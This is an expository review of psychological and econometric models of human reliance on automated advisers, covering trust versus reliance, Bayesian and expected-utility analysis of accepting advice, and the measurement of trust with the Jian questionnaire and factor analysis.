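# Econometric and Psychological Models of Human Reliance on Automated Systems

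## What it means to rely on an automated adviser

Reliance on automation means following a machine's advice or leaving a machine in control of a task. Pilots rely on autopilots, loan officers on risk scores and students on chatbots, and all of them must decide whether to do so without knowing if the machine is right this time. Psychologists, engineers, economists and computer scientists model that decision to predict when people will rely on a machine and to explain why they sometimes accept bad recommendations or reject good ones.

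Lee and See (2004) define automation broadly, as any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes, in *Trust in Automation*, a review whose definitions many later studies borrow. An autopilot controls a process, while an automated adviser produces a recommendation, sometimes with a probability attached, and leaves the final decision to a person. People can rely on either kind partially, as when a pilot uses one mode of an autopilot and ignores the rest, but most models simplify reliance to a yes or a no.

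### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. Researchers mostly measure it by asking people how much they trust the system. Reliance is a behaviour. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) describes it as what a user does as a result of a system's advice. An observer can measure it from a log of decisions.

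Experimenters have often used the word "trust" both for following a machine's advice and for the attitude people report in a questionnaire. Scharowski and colleagues compared two experiments on explanations. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and the experimenters counted how often they followed the machine and called that trust. In the other, people studied an algorithm for university admissions and filled in a trust questionnaire. Explanations raised "trust" in the first experiment but not in the second. The results may not conflict, because the experimenters measured different things.

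People can rely on a machine they distrust. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students about help from AI and from human experts. One student called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." At that hour, nobody is around to check the answer, and there is no time to wait for someone. The interviews show that this kind of reliance happens, but eight are too few to show how common it is.

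People can also trust an automated system without relying on it, simply because they enjoy doing the task themselves. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, asked 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance systems why they switch them off. Many of the answers amount to distrust, such as expecting the car to fail at a difficult junction. But some drivers switch the system off because they like driving, and they could still trust it completely. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, found similar evidence when they surveyed 289 US adults about everyday tasks that an AI agent might take over. People who trusted the agent more wanted more automation, while people who feared losing personal fulfilment wanted less, even in a statistical model that accounted for their trust. Respondents said what they would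 want in imagined scenarios, so the survey is only indirect evidence about what people would do.

Other motives also affect whether people's reliance matches their trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk among these motives. Time pressure can increase or reduce reliance. It led the student to use a tool they distrusted, whereas Lee and See describe operators who trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on.

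### Misuse and disuse

The standard terms for describing how reliance goes wrong come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Use is voluntarily turning automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. Because this happens before operators have a choice to make, models of individual reliance mostly leave it out.

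Lee and See give one example of operators relying too much on automation and one of operators relying too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

Researchers who study AI advice tend to speak of over-reliance, which is accepting advice that one should have rejected, and under-reliance, which is rejecting advice that one should have accepted. "Should have" can mean two things. In the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), it usually means that the advice turned out wrong or right. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army, instead starts from a rational decision maker,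 who relies on an aid whenever doing so maximises gains or minimises losses. Disuse is then failing to rely on the aid when relying on it would do this, and misuse is relying on it when it would not. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) takes a similar approach, in which operators may overlook that they have a choice or misjudge the value of each option.

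Dzindolet and colleagues report experiments that produced both misuse and disuse with much the same task. Participants saw about 200 photographs of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and said whether each showed a camouflaged soldier. In one experiment, they saw an automated detector's answer before giving their own. They erred on 27% of the pictures that the detector got wrong and 13% of those it got right, which the researchers count as more misuse than disuse. In other experiments, participants answered before seeing the detector's answer. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the detector's would earn them canteen coupons. Among those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own answers.

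The report attributes the reversal to the order of events, but the measure also changed: the first figures come from answers to single pictures, and the last from one choice about payment. Some of the participants behind the 27% figure would also have missed the soldier without any help, so sharing the detector's error doesn't prove that they followed it.

### One loan application, two opinions

Working out what a person should do with advice takes some arithmetic. Suppose a system predicts with 80% confidence that a loan applicant will default, while the user, who has read the file, is 60% sure that the applicant will repay. The user must enter one of the two predictions. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses β. Wang, Lu and Yin (2022), in *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?*, used these payoffs in an experiment with real loan records, setting β at 0.5 for some participants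 and at 2 for others.

Both percentages are degrees of belief. The applicant will either default or repay, and the 60% describes how sure the user is, given what the user knows. Someone with different information can reasonably hold a different figure. We can still test whether a source's figures should be trusted. The system is calibrated if 80% of the applicants to whom it assigns an 80% chance of default do default. Since the user is 60% sure that the applicant will repay, the user is 40% sure that the advice is right.

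Bayes' rule tells the user how to revise that 40% on learning the system's view. It is simplest in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if the applicant will default than if the applicant will repay. The user starts with default odds of 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. If half of all applicants default, a calibrated 80% prediction of default has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4. Multiplying the two gives odds of 8/3, or a probability of 8/11, about 73%. The user, who had leaned towards repayment, should now lean fairly clearly towards default.

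Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1−p)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. The user's log-odds are −0.41 and the system's are +1.39, so the sum is 0.98. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts this sum back into a probability, which is again 73%. If two independent sources each give the same outcome a probability of 80%, the combined probability is 94%.

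Wang and colleagues call this way of combining opinions naive Bayes. It is naive because it assumes that the two opinions are independent given the loan's outcome, even though the user and the system read the same file. If the user's doubt rests entirely on a credit score that the system has already taken into account, it adds no new information, and the right estimate is the system's 80%.

The result also depends on the assumption that half of all applicants default. Suppose instead that the base rate, the share of applicants who default, is one in five, and that both opinions already account for it. The starting odds are then 1/4. For the system to reach odds of 4, its evidence must have a likelihood ratio of 16. The user's evidence also points towards default, with a likelihood ratio of 8/3, although the user, at odds of 2/3, still thinks repayment more likely. The combined odds are 1/4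 × 16 × 8/3, or about 10.7, which is a probability of 91%. The simple sum does not give this result because it counts the base rate twice.

Neglecting base rates can contribute to disuse, which Parasuraman and Riley attribute largely to false alarms. If an alarm goes off for 99% of faulty machines and 1% of healthy ones, and one machine in a thousand is faulty, the odds that a given alarm is genuine are 1/999 × 99, or about 1 to 10. About ten alarms in eleven are therefore false, and operators who learn to ignore them are responding to how often they have seen the alarm be wrong.

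### When accepting pays

Write c for the chance, as the user believes it after weighing everything, that the advice is right. The expected utility of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. Accepting the advice earns 1 with probability c and costs β with probability 1 − c:

u(accept) = c − β(1 − c) = (1 + β)c − β

With only two predictions available, rejecting the advice means entering the opposite one, which is right whenever the advice is wrong:

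u(reject) = (1 − c) − βc = 1 − (1 + β)c

Subtracting the second from the first leaves (1 + β)(2c − 1). The factor 1 + β is always positive, so accepting is better exactly when c is greater than one half. The stakes change how much the decision matters and never which option is better. For the loan, with c at 8/11:

| β | u(accept) | u(reject) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | −0.09 |
| 2 | 0.18 | −1.18 |
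| 10 | −2.00 | −7.00 |

In the last row the user expects to lose either way and should accept all the same, because accepting loses less.

The threshold is one half because the user has to answer and both kinds of mistake carry the same penalty. Real lenders may lose far more on a default than on turning away a good customer. If wrongly refusing a loan loses 1 and wrongly granting one loses 4, while correct decisions still earn 1, the threshold falls to 2/7 (about 29%), so a user should act on a warning of default that they think has a 30% chance of being right.

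With equal costs and the naive Bayes sum, the rule simplifies to accepting the system's prediction if the system is surer of it than the user is of the opposite one. A user who is 85% sure of repayment should overrule the system, and one who is 60% sure should not. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a similar comparison in their psychological framework, in which people weigh how reliable the aid seems against how reliable they think they are, and go wrong when they misjudge either.

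The threshold also separates the two meanings of over-reliance. A user who accepts advice believing it is correct with probability c = 8/11 chooses well by expected utility. If that belief is accurate, 3 in 11 of these acceptances will still be wrong, and a researcher who scores decisions by outcome will record each of those as over-reliance.

Explanations of what people do fall into two families. One, which includes Lee and See's theory, treats reliance as the result of trust, an attitude that strengthens or weakens with experience of a machine. It has to explain how a machine's behaviour shapes that attitude, and how people's attitudes and behaviour can differ, as with the student and the driver. The other family treats reliance as a choice under uncertainty, with beliefs and payoffs like those of the loan. It has to explain the 81% who turned down a better detector with coupons at stake.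 Its models therefore often allow people to distort the probabilities they are given (probability weighting), or to choose the better option more often but not always (logit choice). Researchers also have to infer c from people's choices because they can't observe it directly.

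## Psychological theories of trust in automation

Theories of trust in automation grew out of theories of trust between people. In 1975 and again in 1984, the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might affect how operators use automation much as it affects how people depend on one another. The psychologist Bonnie Muir developed this idea into a theory in papers published in 1987 and 1994.

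### From people to machines

Muir combined two accounts of human trust. The sociologist Bernard Barber had divided trust into expectations of persistence (that the world will carry on as usual), of competence, and that people will fulfil their duty to put someone else's interests first. The psychologist John Rempel and colleagues, who studied couples, had described trust as growing in stages, in which partners first find each other predictable, then dependable, and finally have faith in each other. Muir expected operators to go through the same stages with a machine.

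*Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (Muir and Moray, 1996) supported only part of this account. Participants supervised a simulated industrial process. Their trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that had no effect on the system's overall performance. But Lee and See report that the stages came in the opposite order to the one predicted, with faith mattering early, followed by dependability and then predictability. Operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose trusted that purpose from the start. Lee and See conclude that trust develops from whatever information people have, in no fixed order.

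Many later researchers took their account of human trust from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). The paper defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. Trust depends on the other party's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, benevolence is wanting to do good to the trusting person apart from any profit, and integrity is keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts. A junior colleague would be unwise to confess mistakes to a mentor who is able and honest but has no attachment to them. A kind mentor who doesn't know how the company works could damage the colleague's career.

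Mayer and colleagues add a fourth factor, the propensity to trust. This is a stable trait that matters most before someone knows anything about the other party. They also distinguish trust from acting on it. In their model, people take a risk when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation, and the outcome then changes their view of the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. This comparison of trust with risk is hard to test because the model has no common scale for the two.

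### What trust in a machine depends on

Lee and See adapt ability, integrity and benevolence to automation as performance, process and purpose, respectively. Performance is what the system does and has done, including how reliable it is. Process is how the system works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers made it and whether people are using it as intended. A loan officer might trust a system's warning that a borrower will default because past warnings were right, because the system uses relevant information such as missed payments, or because the bank commissioned it to prevent losses.

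People also infer one ground for trust from another, as when they take a good record as a sign of a sound algorithm. Lee and See argue that trust is more robust when it has several grounds. An officer who knows only the system's record has no other reason to trust it after a run of errors, while one who understands the algorithm may see why the errors happened. This could explain why trust seems robust in some studies and fragile in others. To test that explanation, researchers would have to measure people's grounds for trust before the errors occur, because otherwise they could make it fit either result afterwards.

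There is some evidence that the grounds for trust are distinct. John Lee and Neville Moray asked operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant to rate their trust on separate scales. Changes in the plant's performance explained more of the variation in ratings of performance than in the other ratings. The presence of a fault had its largest effect on ratings of process.

Information about a system can affect trust by three routes. In the analytic route, people use evidence to estimate how likely the system is to succeed. Lee and See think this route gives a useful standard for how much people should trust a system, but that people seldom calculate so carefully. In the analogical route, people judge the system by category, rule or reputation. In one experiment, for example, false alarms tended to slow people's responses, but gossip that understated how often they occurred counteracted this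 effect.

The affective route works through feeling, and Lee and See consider it the most influential. Part of their evidence comes from a gambling task in which healthy players showed a bodily stress response to risky choices, and began avoiding them, before they could say which choices were risky. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex kept choosing badly, although they could still reason well. This shows that feelings can guide decisions under uncertainty, but the task involved no automation. More direct evidence comes from a study of systems that point out possible targets, in which more realistic images increased both trust and reliance. However, the viewers may have inferred that a system with more realistic images was more accurate. That would be an analytic judgement, even though image realism is a poor guide to accuracy.

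### From belief to behaviour and back

Lee and See connect trust with reliance through a sequence borrowed from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs about a system produce an attitude towards it (trust), which contributes to an intention, which leads to behaviour. Mayer and colleagues' "willingness" is an intention, one step after the attitude, so a questionnaire based on their definition may measure something closer to behaviour.

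Self-confidence, workload, perceived risk and the effort of switching the system on combine with trust to form a person's intention to rely on an automated system. Lack of time or a mistake in setting up the system can then prevent the person from acting on that intention.

The sequence is also a loop, because whether a person relies on a system affects what they learn about it. An operator who runs a pump by hand learns nothing new about its automatic controller and has little reason to start trusting it, whereas one who hands the pump over can watch the controller work. The loop is weaker for systems that only supply information, since people can see whether a warning was right even if they ignored it.

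Because trust affects use and use affects trust, small initial differences can grow. Suppose two operators have almost the same trust in a good automatic controller, but only one trusts it enough to try it. That operator sees it succeed and trusts it more, while the other continues to work manually. Someone who observed them only later might mistakenly attribute the difference in their behavior to very different personalities.

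### When trust matches the machine

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches the automation's capabilities. Overtrust exceeds those capabilities and can lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of them and can lead to disuse. "Calibrated" has a looser meaning here than for stated probabilities, because a trust rating of five out of seven doesn't correspond to any particular success rate.

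Appropriate trust requires resolution and specificity as well as good calibration on average. Resolution is how much trust changes when a system's capability changes. Specificity is whether people trust particular parts of the system separately (functional specificity) and adjust their trust as the system changes over time (temporal specificity).

Suppose a loan system correctly assesses 90% of salaried applicants and 60% of self-employed ones, the two groups are equal in size, and a loan officer working alone correctly assesses 70% of each. An officer who expects the system to be right 75% of the time for both groups is correct about its average accuracy. This officer always follows the system, because 75% is better than 70%, and gets 75% of cases right. An officer who knew the system's accuracy for each group would follow it only for salaried applicants and get 80% right. An officer who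 expected 78% for salaried applicants and 72% for self-employed ones would have noticed the difference, but at such low resolution that both estimates would still exceed 70%, so this officer would also follow the system every time.

People's trust shows some functional specificity. Lee and See report that a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

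### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

Hoff and Bashir (2015) sorted the influences on trust differently, by how long they last. They reviewed 127 experiments published between 2002 and 2013 and arranged the results in three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation. *Trust in automated vehicles* lists age, gender, culture and personality among its sources. Situational trust depends on current conditions, including the task, the surroundings and the person's self-confidence. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* adds mood, engagement and fatigue. Learned trust comes from what a person knows about a system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes an initial part, formed before use, and a dynamic part, which changes during use.

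Hoff and Bashir's layers form a classification, with no formula attached, but each suggests a different kind of term in a predictive model:

| Layer | Variables | Term in a model |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional | Age, gender, culture, personality | A constant for each person |
| Situational | Self-confidence, mood, fatigue, workload, task, surroundings | Predictors that change between decisions |
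| Initial learned | Reputation, experience of similar systems | A starting value for each person and system |
| Dynamic learned | Successes and failures the person has seen | A value that changes with use |

The simplest model would add these terms together. To estimate it, researchers would need to observe the same people repeatedly, in different situations and with different systems, because a trusting person and a suspicious person who has had good experiences can give the same rating.

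Simple addition is probably wrong, however. In a study of a navigation aid, errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers who knew the city and were confident of finding their own way than among drivers in an unfamiliar city. A model would need an interaction term for self-confidence and errors. If Mayer and colleagues are right about propensity, the constant for each person should also matter less as they gain experience.

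*In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) measured dispositional and situational variables together. The researchers asked 126 students to choose the safest route for a military convoy. A map recommended one route and an intelligence officer, speaking on video, recommended another. Students with higher dispositional trust trusted both more, but the link was stronger for the officer (a standardised coefficient of 0.50) than for the map (0.33). This may be because the questionnaire asked about trust in people, with items such as belief in human goodness. Students who reported a higher workload trusted the map less, and those who saw more risk trusted the officer more.

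These are correlations from a single decision, and the workload scale had low internal consistency. Dispositional trust, workload and perceived risk together explained 33% of the variation in trust in the officer. The paper reports 23% for trust in the map, but its test statistic implies about 17%. The students had used the map only once, so dynamic learned trust had little chance to contribute to their trust in it.

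### Predictions that could fail

Lee and Moray found that trust fell over time after a fault and recovered gradually, but it did not recover fully when the automation's reliability improved. Lee and See suggest that this may be partly because operators who had switched to manual control could not see the improvement. If so, trust should recover faster in systems that people can observe without relying on them.

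Alternatively, bad experiences may count for more than good ones. *Toward a Unified Theory of Learned Trust in Interpersonal and Human-Machine Interactions* (2019) reproduces this asymmetry, and the greater effect of early breaches of trust, in a computer model of human learning. If so, trust should recover slowly even in people who can watch the system improve. An experimenter could compare the two explanations by showing some operators, while they work by hand, what the automation would have done.

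The loop also implies that early experience has lasting effects. There is some evidence that when a system starts out unreliable, people trust it and rely on it less even after it improves. Experiments that vary early reliability are better evidence for this than the fact that some operators always use automation and others never do, because fixed personal tastes could explain that pattern equally well.

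Studies have found that a small erratic error damages trust in a machine more than a large constant one does, so trust does not depend only on the average size of the errors. This finding fits Lee and See's emphasis on process, because an operator who understands a constant error can correct for it. It also fits a purely rational account, in which an error matters little if the operator can correct for it.

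In an experiment with automation of constant reliability, people who scored high on a complacency scale detected more of the automation's failures (53.4%) than low scorers did (18.7%). Lee and See suggest, as a hypothesis for further research, that people with high dispositional trust may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do. The experiment gives modellers reason not to assume that a trusting disposition leads to over-reliance.

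### Trust or only reliance

Mayer and colleagues restricted their theory of trust to parties that people perceive as acting with volition. They write that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. On that view, people may rely on an autopilot without trusting it in the full sense.

Many philosophers think that trust requires more than predictable behaviour. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) cites Annette Baier, for whom trust means relying on someone's good will and not just on their dependable habits, and Russell Hardin, who held that we trust people when we believe that their interests include our own. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarises a related argument by the philosopher Mark Ryan about a sexist employer who treats female employees well only from fear of social sanctions. The employees can predict good treatment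 from past behaviour, yet this seems too little for trust. Ryan thinks that our relation to AI is similar, because we can predict its behaviour but there are no good motives behind it.

If this is correct, trust in an adviser may be just an estimate of how often the adviser is right. The loan calculation already includes such an estimate, so a model of reliance would not need to include trust as a separate attitude.

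Some replies change what the word "trust" applies to. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) describes a "duality of trust", in which people rely on a technology and trust its supplier. *Contextual Trust* (2023) builds on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's view of trust as an unquestioning attitude, which people can take towards objects as well as persons. To predict behaviour, though, researchers need to know whether anything besides estimated reliability affects what people do.

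Lee and See accept that automation has no intentions, but argue that it embodies its designers' intentions and that people attribute motives to machines, especially ones that talk. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) similarly argues that people may attribute intent to an AI model, whereas they attribute none to a stool and so don't feel betrayed when it collapses.

The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky and colleagues tested whether people delegate differently to a machine than to a person. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller, which some of them believed was another person. Participants who believed this delegated more when they thought that others saw them as untrustworthy. This pattern did not appear among those who knew that they were using a machine, and their trust was more closely related to their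 decisions to delegate.

The result partly supports both sides. An estimate of the pump controller's reliability can't easily explain why participants' view of their own reputation mattered. What people think they are dealing with can therefore change their behaviour. But participants who knew they were using a machine did not show this social concern and behaved much as the philosophers would expect. The case for a separate attitude is therefore stronger for machines that people treat as social partners than for pump controllers.

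### Revisions for chatbots and agents

In *The User-In-Context Framework*, Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) argue that theories of trust in automation explain only part of how people respond to chatbots, because researchers developed them for limited tasks with outputs that are fairly easy to measure. Chatbots are closer to social partners than the systems used for such tasks. The paper cites experiments in which people were polite in return to a computer while denying that computers deserved politeness.

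Memory also changes the feedback loop between trust and reliance. An operator's reliance on a pump controller determines what the operator sees of its performance. When a chatbot remembers its user, relying on it also changes how it behaves, so it behaves quite differently in the user's five-hundredth conversation than in the tenth. A company can also update the model without telling anyone, in which case a user's trust may be based on experience with a version that has been replaced.

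Fabes and colleagues propose a map of influences that runs from the user and the chatbot outwards to company policies and culture. They call it a heuristic and give no rule for combining the influences, so it is more useful for choosing variables than for predicting reliance. The map also includes the system's adaptation to its user, a variable missing from Hoff and Bashir's layers.

The model in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the older theory. It concerns how accurately people assess a system's trustworthiness, a problem that Lee and See treated as calibration.

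AI agents raise a different problem because they carry out tasks themselves. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, points out that most research on trust concerns systems that recommend or inform. When an agent sends an email, its user has to judge both whether the message is correct and whether the agent should have sent it. Most experiments on AI advice let people observe how often the AI's answers are correct, which is evidence only for the first judgment.

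## Questionnaires that measure trust

Researchers can't observe an attitude such as trust directly, so they infer it from people's answers. The simplest method is to ask people once how much they trust a system. But a single answer also depends on the wording, on carelessness and on what each person takes "trust" to mean. Most questionnaires therefore ask people to rate several statements, called items, and researchers average the ratings so that these influences partly cancel out.

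Lee and Moray used four items, on predictability, dependability, faith and trust. Kohn and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, report that ratings of predictability and dependability followed the same pattern as ratings of trust, which may be why many later researchers kept only the trust item. They identified 30 trust scales and found that researchers most often used measures they had created themselves, which makes results hard to compare across studies.

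The most widely used published scale began in a 1998 report for the US Air Force, *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues objected that earlier questionnaires reflected each researcher's own theory of trust, and they wanted to build one from what people associate with the word "trust". Jian, Bisantz and Colin Drury published the scale as a journal article in 2000.

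### From words to twelve statements

Jian and colleagues collected 138 words from earlier questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English then wrote descriptions of trust and distrust, which supplied 38 more words. The students also marked which words on the original list were related to trust. The researchers dropped 60 words that seemed unrelated or ambiguous, such as "assertion". They report that 96 words remained, although these figures imply 116.

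Next, 120 people at a university rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. Some thought about trust in general, some about trust between people and some about trust in automated systems. The five words most closely related to trust in automated systems were "trustworthy", "loyalty", "reliability", "honor" and "familiarity". For trust between people, "honesty" and "integrity" replaced the last two. Jian and colleagues concluded from overlaps like this that people think of trust in machines much as they think of trust in one another.

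The researchers kept 30 words, half of them positively related to trust and half negatively. Another 30 people, ten for each kind of trust, rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs. A cluster analysis of these ratings joined the most similar words first, then merged the groups step by step into a tree. The number of groups depends on where one cuts the tree. An earlier analysis of the word ratings had produced 11 to 13 groups, so the researchers looked for a cut that would give a similar number and ended up with 12.

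They turned each group of words into a statement. "Cruel" and "harm" became "The system's action will have a harmful or injurious outcome". "Honesty", "promise", "reliability", "trustworthy", "friendship" and "love" became "The system is reliable".

People rate the 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The first five express distrust: the system is deceptive, it behaves in an underhanded manner, I am suspicious of it, I am wary of it, and its actions will do harm. The other seven express trust: I am confident in the system, it provides security, it has integrity, it is dependable, it is reliable, I can trust it, and I am familiar with it.

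Jian and colleagues believed that all 12 items measure a single dimension. Across the words they tested, average ratings for trust and distrust in automated systems had a correlation of −0.95. They concluded that trust and distrust are opposites and don't need separate scales. Researchers who follow them subtract each distrust rating from 8 to reverse it, then average all 12 numbers into one score.

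### Gaps in the procedure

The correlation of −0.95 is between the words' average ratings for trust and their average ratings for distrust. "Honesty" goes with trust and against distrust, and "deception" does the opposite. The correlation doesn't show that a person who trusts a particular system has little distrust of it, because nobody in the three studies rated an actual system, and no participant in the second study rated the words for both trust and distrust.

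Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for research on human–robot interaction, found that the scale met 6 of their 13 criteria. Jian and colleagues had not defined trust or reported any tests of reliability or validity. Participants had rated single words, and anyone who associated trust with love may not have been thinking about how reliable something is. The scale consists of statements, but the reviewers could find no account of how the researchers had derived them from the words, and it was unclear whether anyone had tested them.

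The reviewers also noticed that the word groups behind the scale seem to match the tree for trust between people. This is probably because the 1998 report swapped the captions of its two diagrams. Its text pairs "fidelity" with "loyalty" for machines and lists it alone for people, but the diagrams show the reverse.

Jian and colleagues presented the scale as a proposal and wrote that researchers should validate it by checking whether ratings fall when a system gets worse. Many researchers used it without waiting for this validation. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found at least 100 reports that used the scale unaltered. They also ran a study, which found that the original version skews ratings positively.

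One possible cause is the order of the items. All five distrust statements come first, and a person who has just denied that a system is deceptive, underhanded and harmful may then rate it more generously. An experimenter could test this by randomising the order. A constant bias would have little effect on comparisons between two systems on the same scale, but it could mislead researchers who read a score above the midpoint as evidence that people trust a system.

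### Two systems with the same score

Suppose a loan officer rates two systems. One is new, and the officer has no reason to rely on it or to suspect it. The other has assessed salaried applicants well for years but has also turned down self-employed applicants for reasons nobody can explain.

Let T be the average of the seven trust items and D the average of the five distrust items before reversal. The total score is then

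total = (7T + 5(8 − D)) / 12

| System | T | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 2.0 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Old | 5.0 | 5.4 | 4.0 |

Both systems score 4, the midpoint of the scale, but the bank should respond to them differently. The officer needs evidence about the new system, such as its record elsewhere. The old system already has a record, and the officer needs a second check on self-employed applicants.

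If trust and distrust were opposites, such ratings would rarely occur. A low trust score (T) would come with a high distrust score (D), and combining them into one total would lose no information. Whether one score is enough therefore depends on how people's answers correlate.

### One factor or two

Factor analysis answers that question by explaining the correlations between items with a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors. If one attitude F affects all the answers, a person's rating of item i, put on a standard scale, is

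x_i = λ_i F + e_i

The loading λ_i measures how strongly the attitude affects that item, and e_i covers everything specific to the item. The correlation between two items is then the product of their loadings, so items with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.72.

With two factors, the correlation between a trust item and a distrust item is the product of their loadings multiplied by φ, the correlation between the factors. If φ is −1, trust and distrust are opposites and the model reduces to a single factor. If φ is −0.7, two items that would correlate at −0.72 in the single-factor model should correlate at about −0.50, given loadings of the same size.

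In confirmatory factor analysis, researchers state in advance which items belong to which factor and test how well the model reproduces the data. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) did this for Jian's scale in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, with 1,485 US adults. Each participant watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot, and saw one of the two systems perform badly. The bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the bad chatbot gave wrong answers, for example that 50 is bigger than 5,000. After each video, participants rated the scale's 12 items, with "AI" in place of "system".

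In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath and colleagues (2025) tested the scale with written descriptions of AI systems. An initial analysis of answers from 270 people suggested two factors, but the item "I am wary of the system" seemed to belong to both. Using answers from another 270 people, they compared a model that grouped this item with distrust and one that grouped it with trust.

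Three statistics describe how well such models fit. RMSEA measures misfit relative to the model's complexity, and SRMR is roughly the typical gap between the observed correlations and those the model predicts. Lower is better for both. CFI measures how much better the model fits than one in which the items are unrelated, and its best possible value is 1. The last row shows the usual standards for a good fit.

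| Study and model | RMSEA | SRMR | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues, one factor | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.887 |
| Scharowski and colleagues, two factors | 0.103 | 0.051 | 0.952 |
| McGrath and colleagues, "wary" with distrust | 0.09 | – | 0.96 |
| McGrath and colleagues, "wary" with trust | 0.11 | – | 0.94 |
| Standard for good fit | below 0.06 | 0.08 or less | 0.95 or more |

The one-factor model fails all three standards in the larger study. The two-factor model passes two of them, and differs only in estimating φ from the data. This change reduced chi-square, a measure of total misfit, from 2,857 to 1,257. Still, no model in the table meets the standard for RMSEA, so two factors describe the answers better than one, but not fully. McGrath and colleagues report no one-factor model for comparison, so their second study supports the placement of the "wary" item more than it supports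 the use of two factors.

Randall Spain and colleagues also found two factors in a 2008 study of automation. *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version* reports that two factors fitted best when researchers tested a Chinese translation of the scale on samples of 310 and 508 adults.

It is less clear how distinct the two factors are. In the video experiment, Scharowski and colleagues found a correlation of −0.70 between trust scores and distrust scores. That figure pools good and bad systems, which strengthens the correlation because a chatbot that gets basic arithmetic wrong both lowers trust and raises distrust. The means and standard deviations for the four videos imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video. People who saw the same system therefore often combined trust and distrust in ways that a single score would hide.

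### Two attitudes or two kinds of wording

All the distrust items in Jian's scale are negative statements about the system, and nearly all the trust items are positive ones. Some people misread negative statements or give high ratings whatever the statement says. Both research teams acknowledge that either tendency could produce two factors even if trust and distrust were a single attitude.

Scharowski and colleagues reply that trust and distrust are related differently to people's emotions. Trust correlated at 0.41 with positive feelings and −0.32 with negative ones, while distrust correlated at −0.17 and 0.46. They argue that if distrust were merely trust reversed, its correlations should be the same size as those for trust, with the opposite sign.

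This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people who mark high numbers on everything score higher on trust, distrust and both kinds of feeling, which pushes all four correlations upwards. Suppose there is only one attitude, and its true correlations with positive feelings are 0.29 for trust and −0.29 for distrust. Adding 0.12 to each gives the observed 0.41 and −0.17. The figures for negative feelings fit the same explanation, with true correlations of ±0.39 and an upward push of 0.07.

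A better test would word each idea both favorably and unfavorably, such as "The system never misleads me" and "The system is deceptive". If the favorable statement grouped with the trust items, wording would be a likely cause of the two factors. If it grouped with the other statements about deception, there would be stronger evidence for two attitudes.

Scharowski and colleagues also give the example of a person who trusts a chatbot to write poems but distrusts its references to scientific literature, and so uses it for poems and checks its references. This person may have only one kind of attitude, with a high value for poems and a low value for references. Lee and See call this functional specificity. Asking about each task separately would reveal it better than asking about trust and distrust in the chatbot as a whole. The same reply applies to the example of the old loan system.

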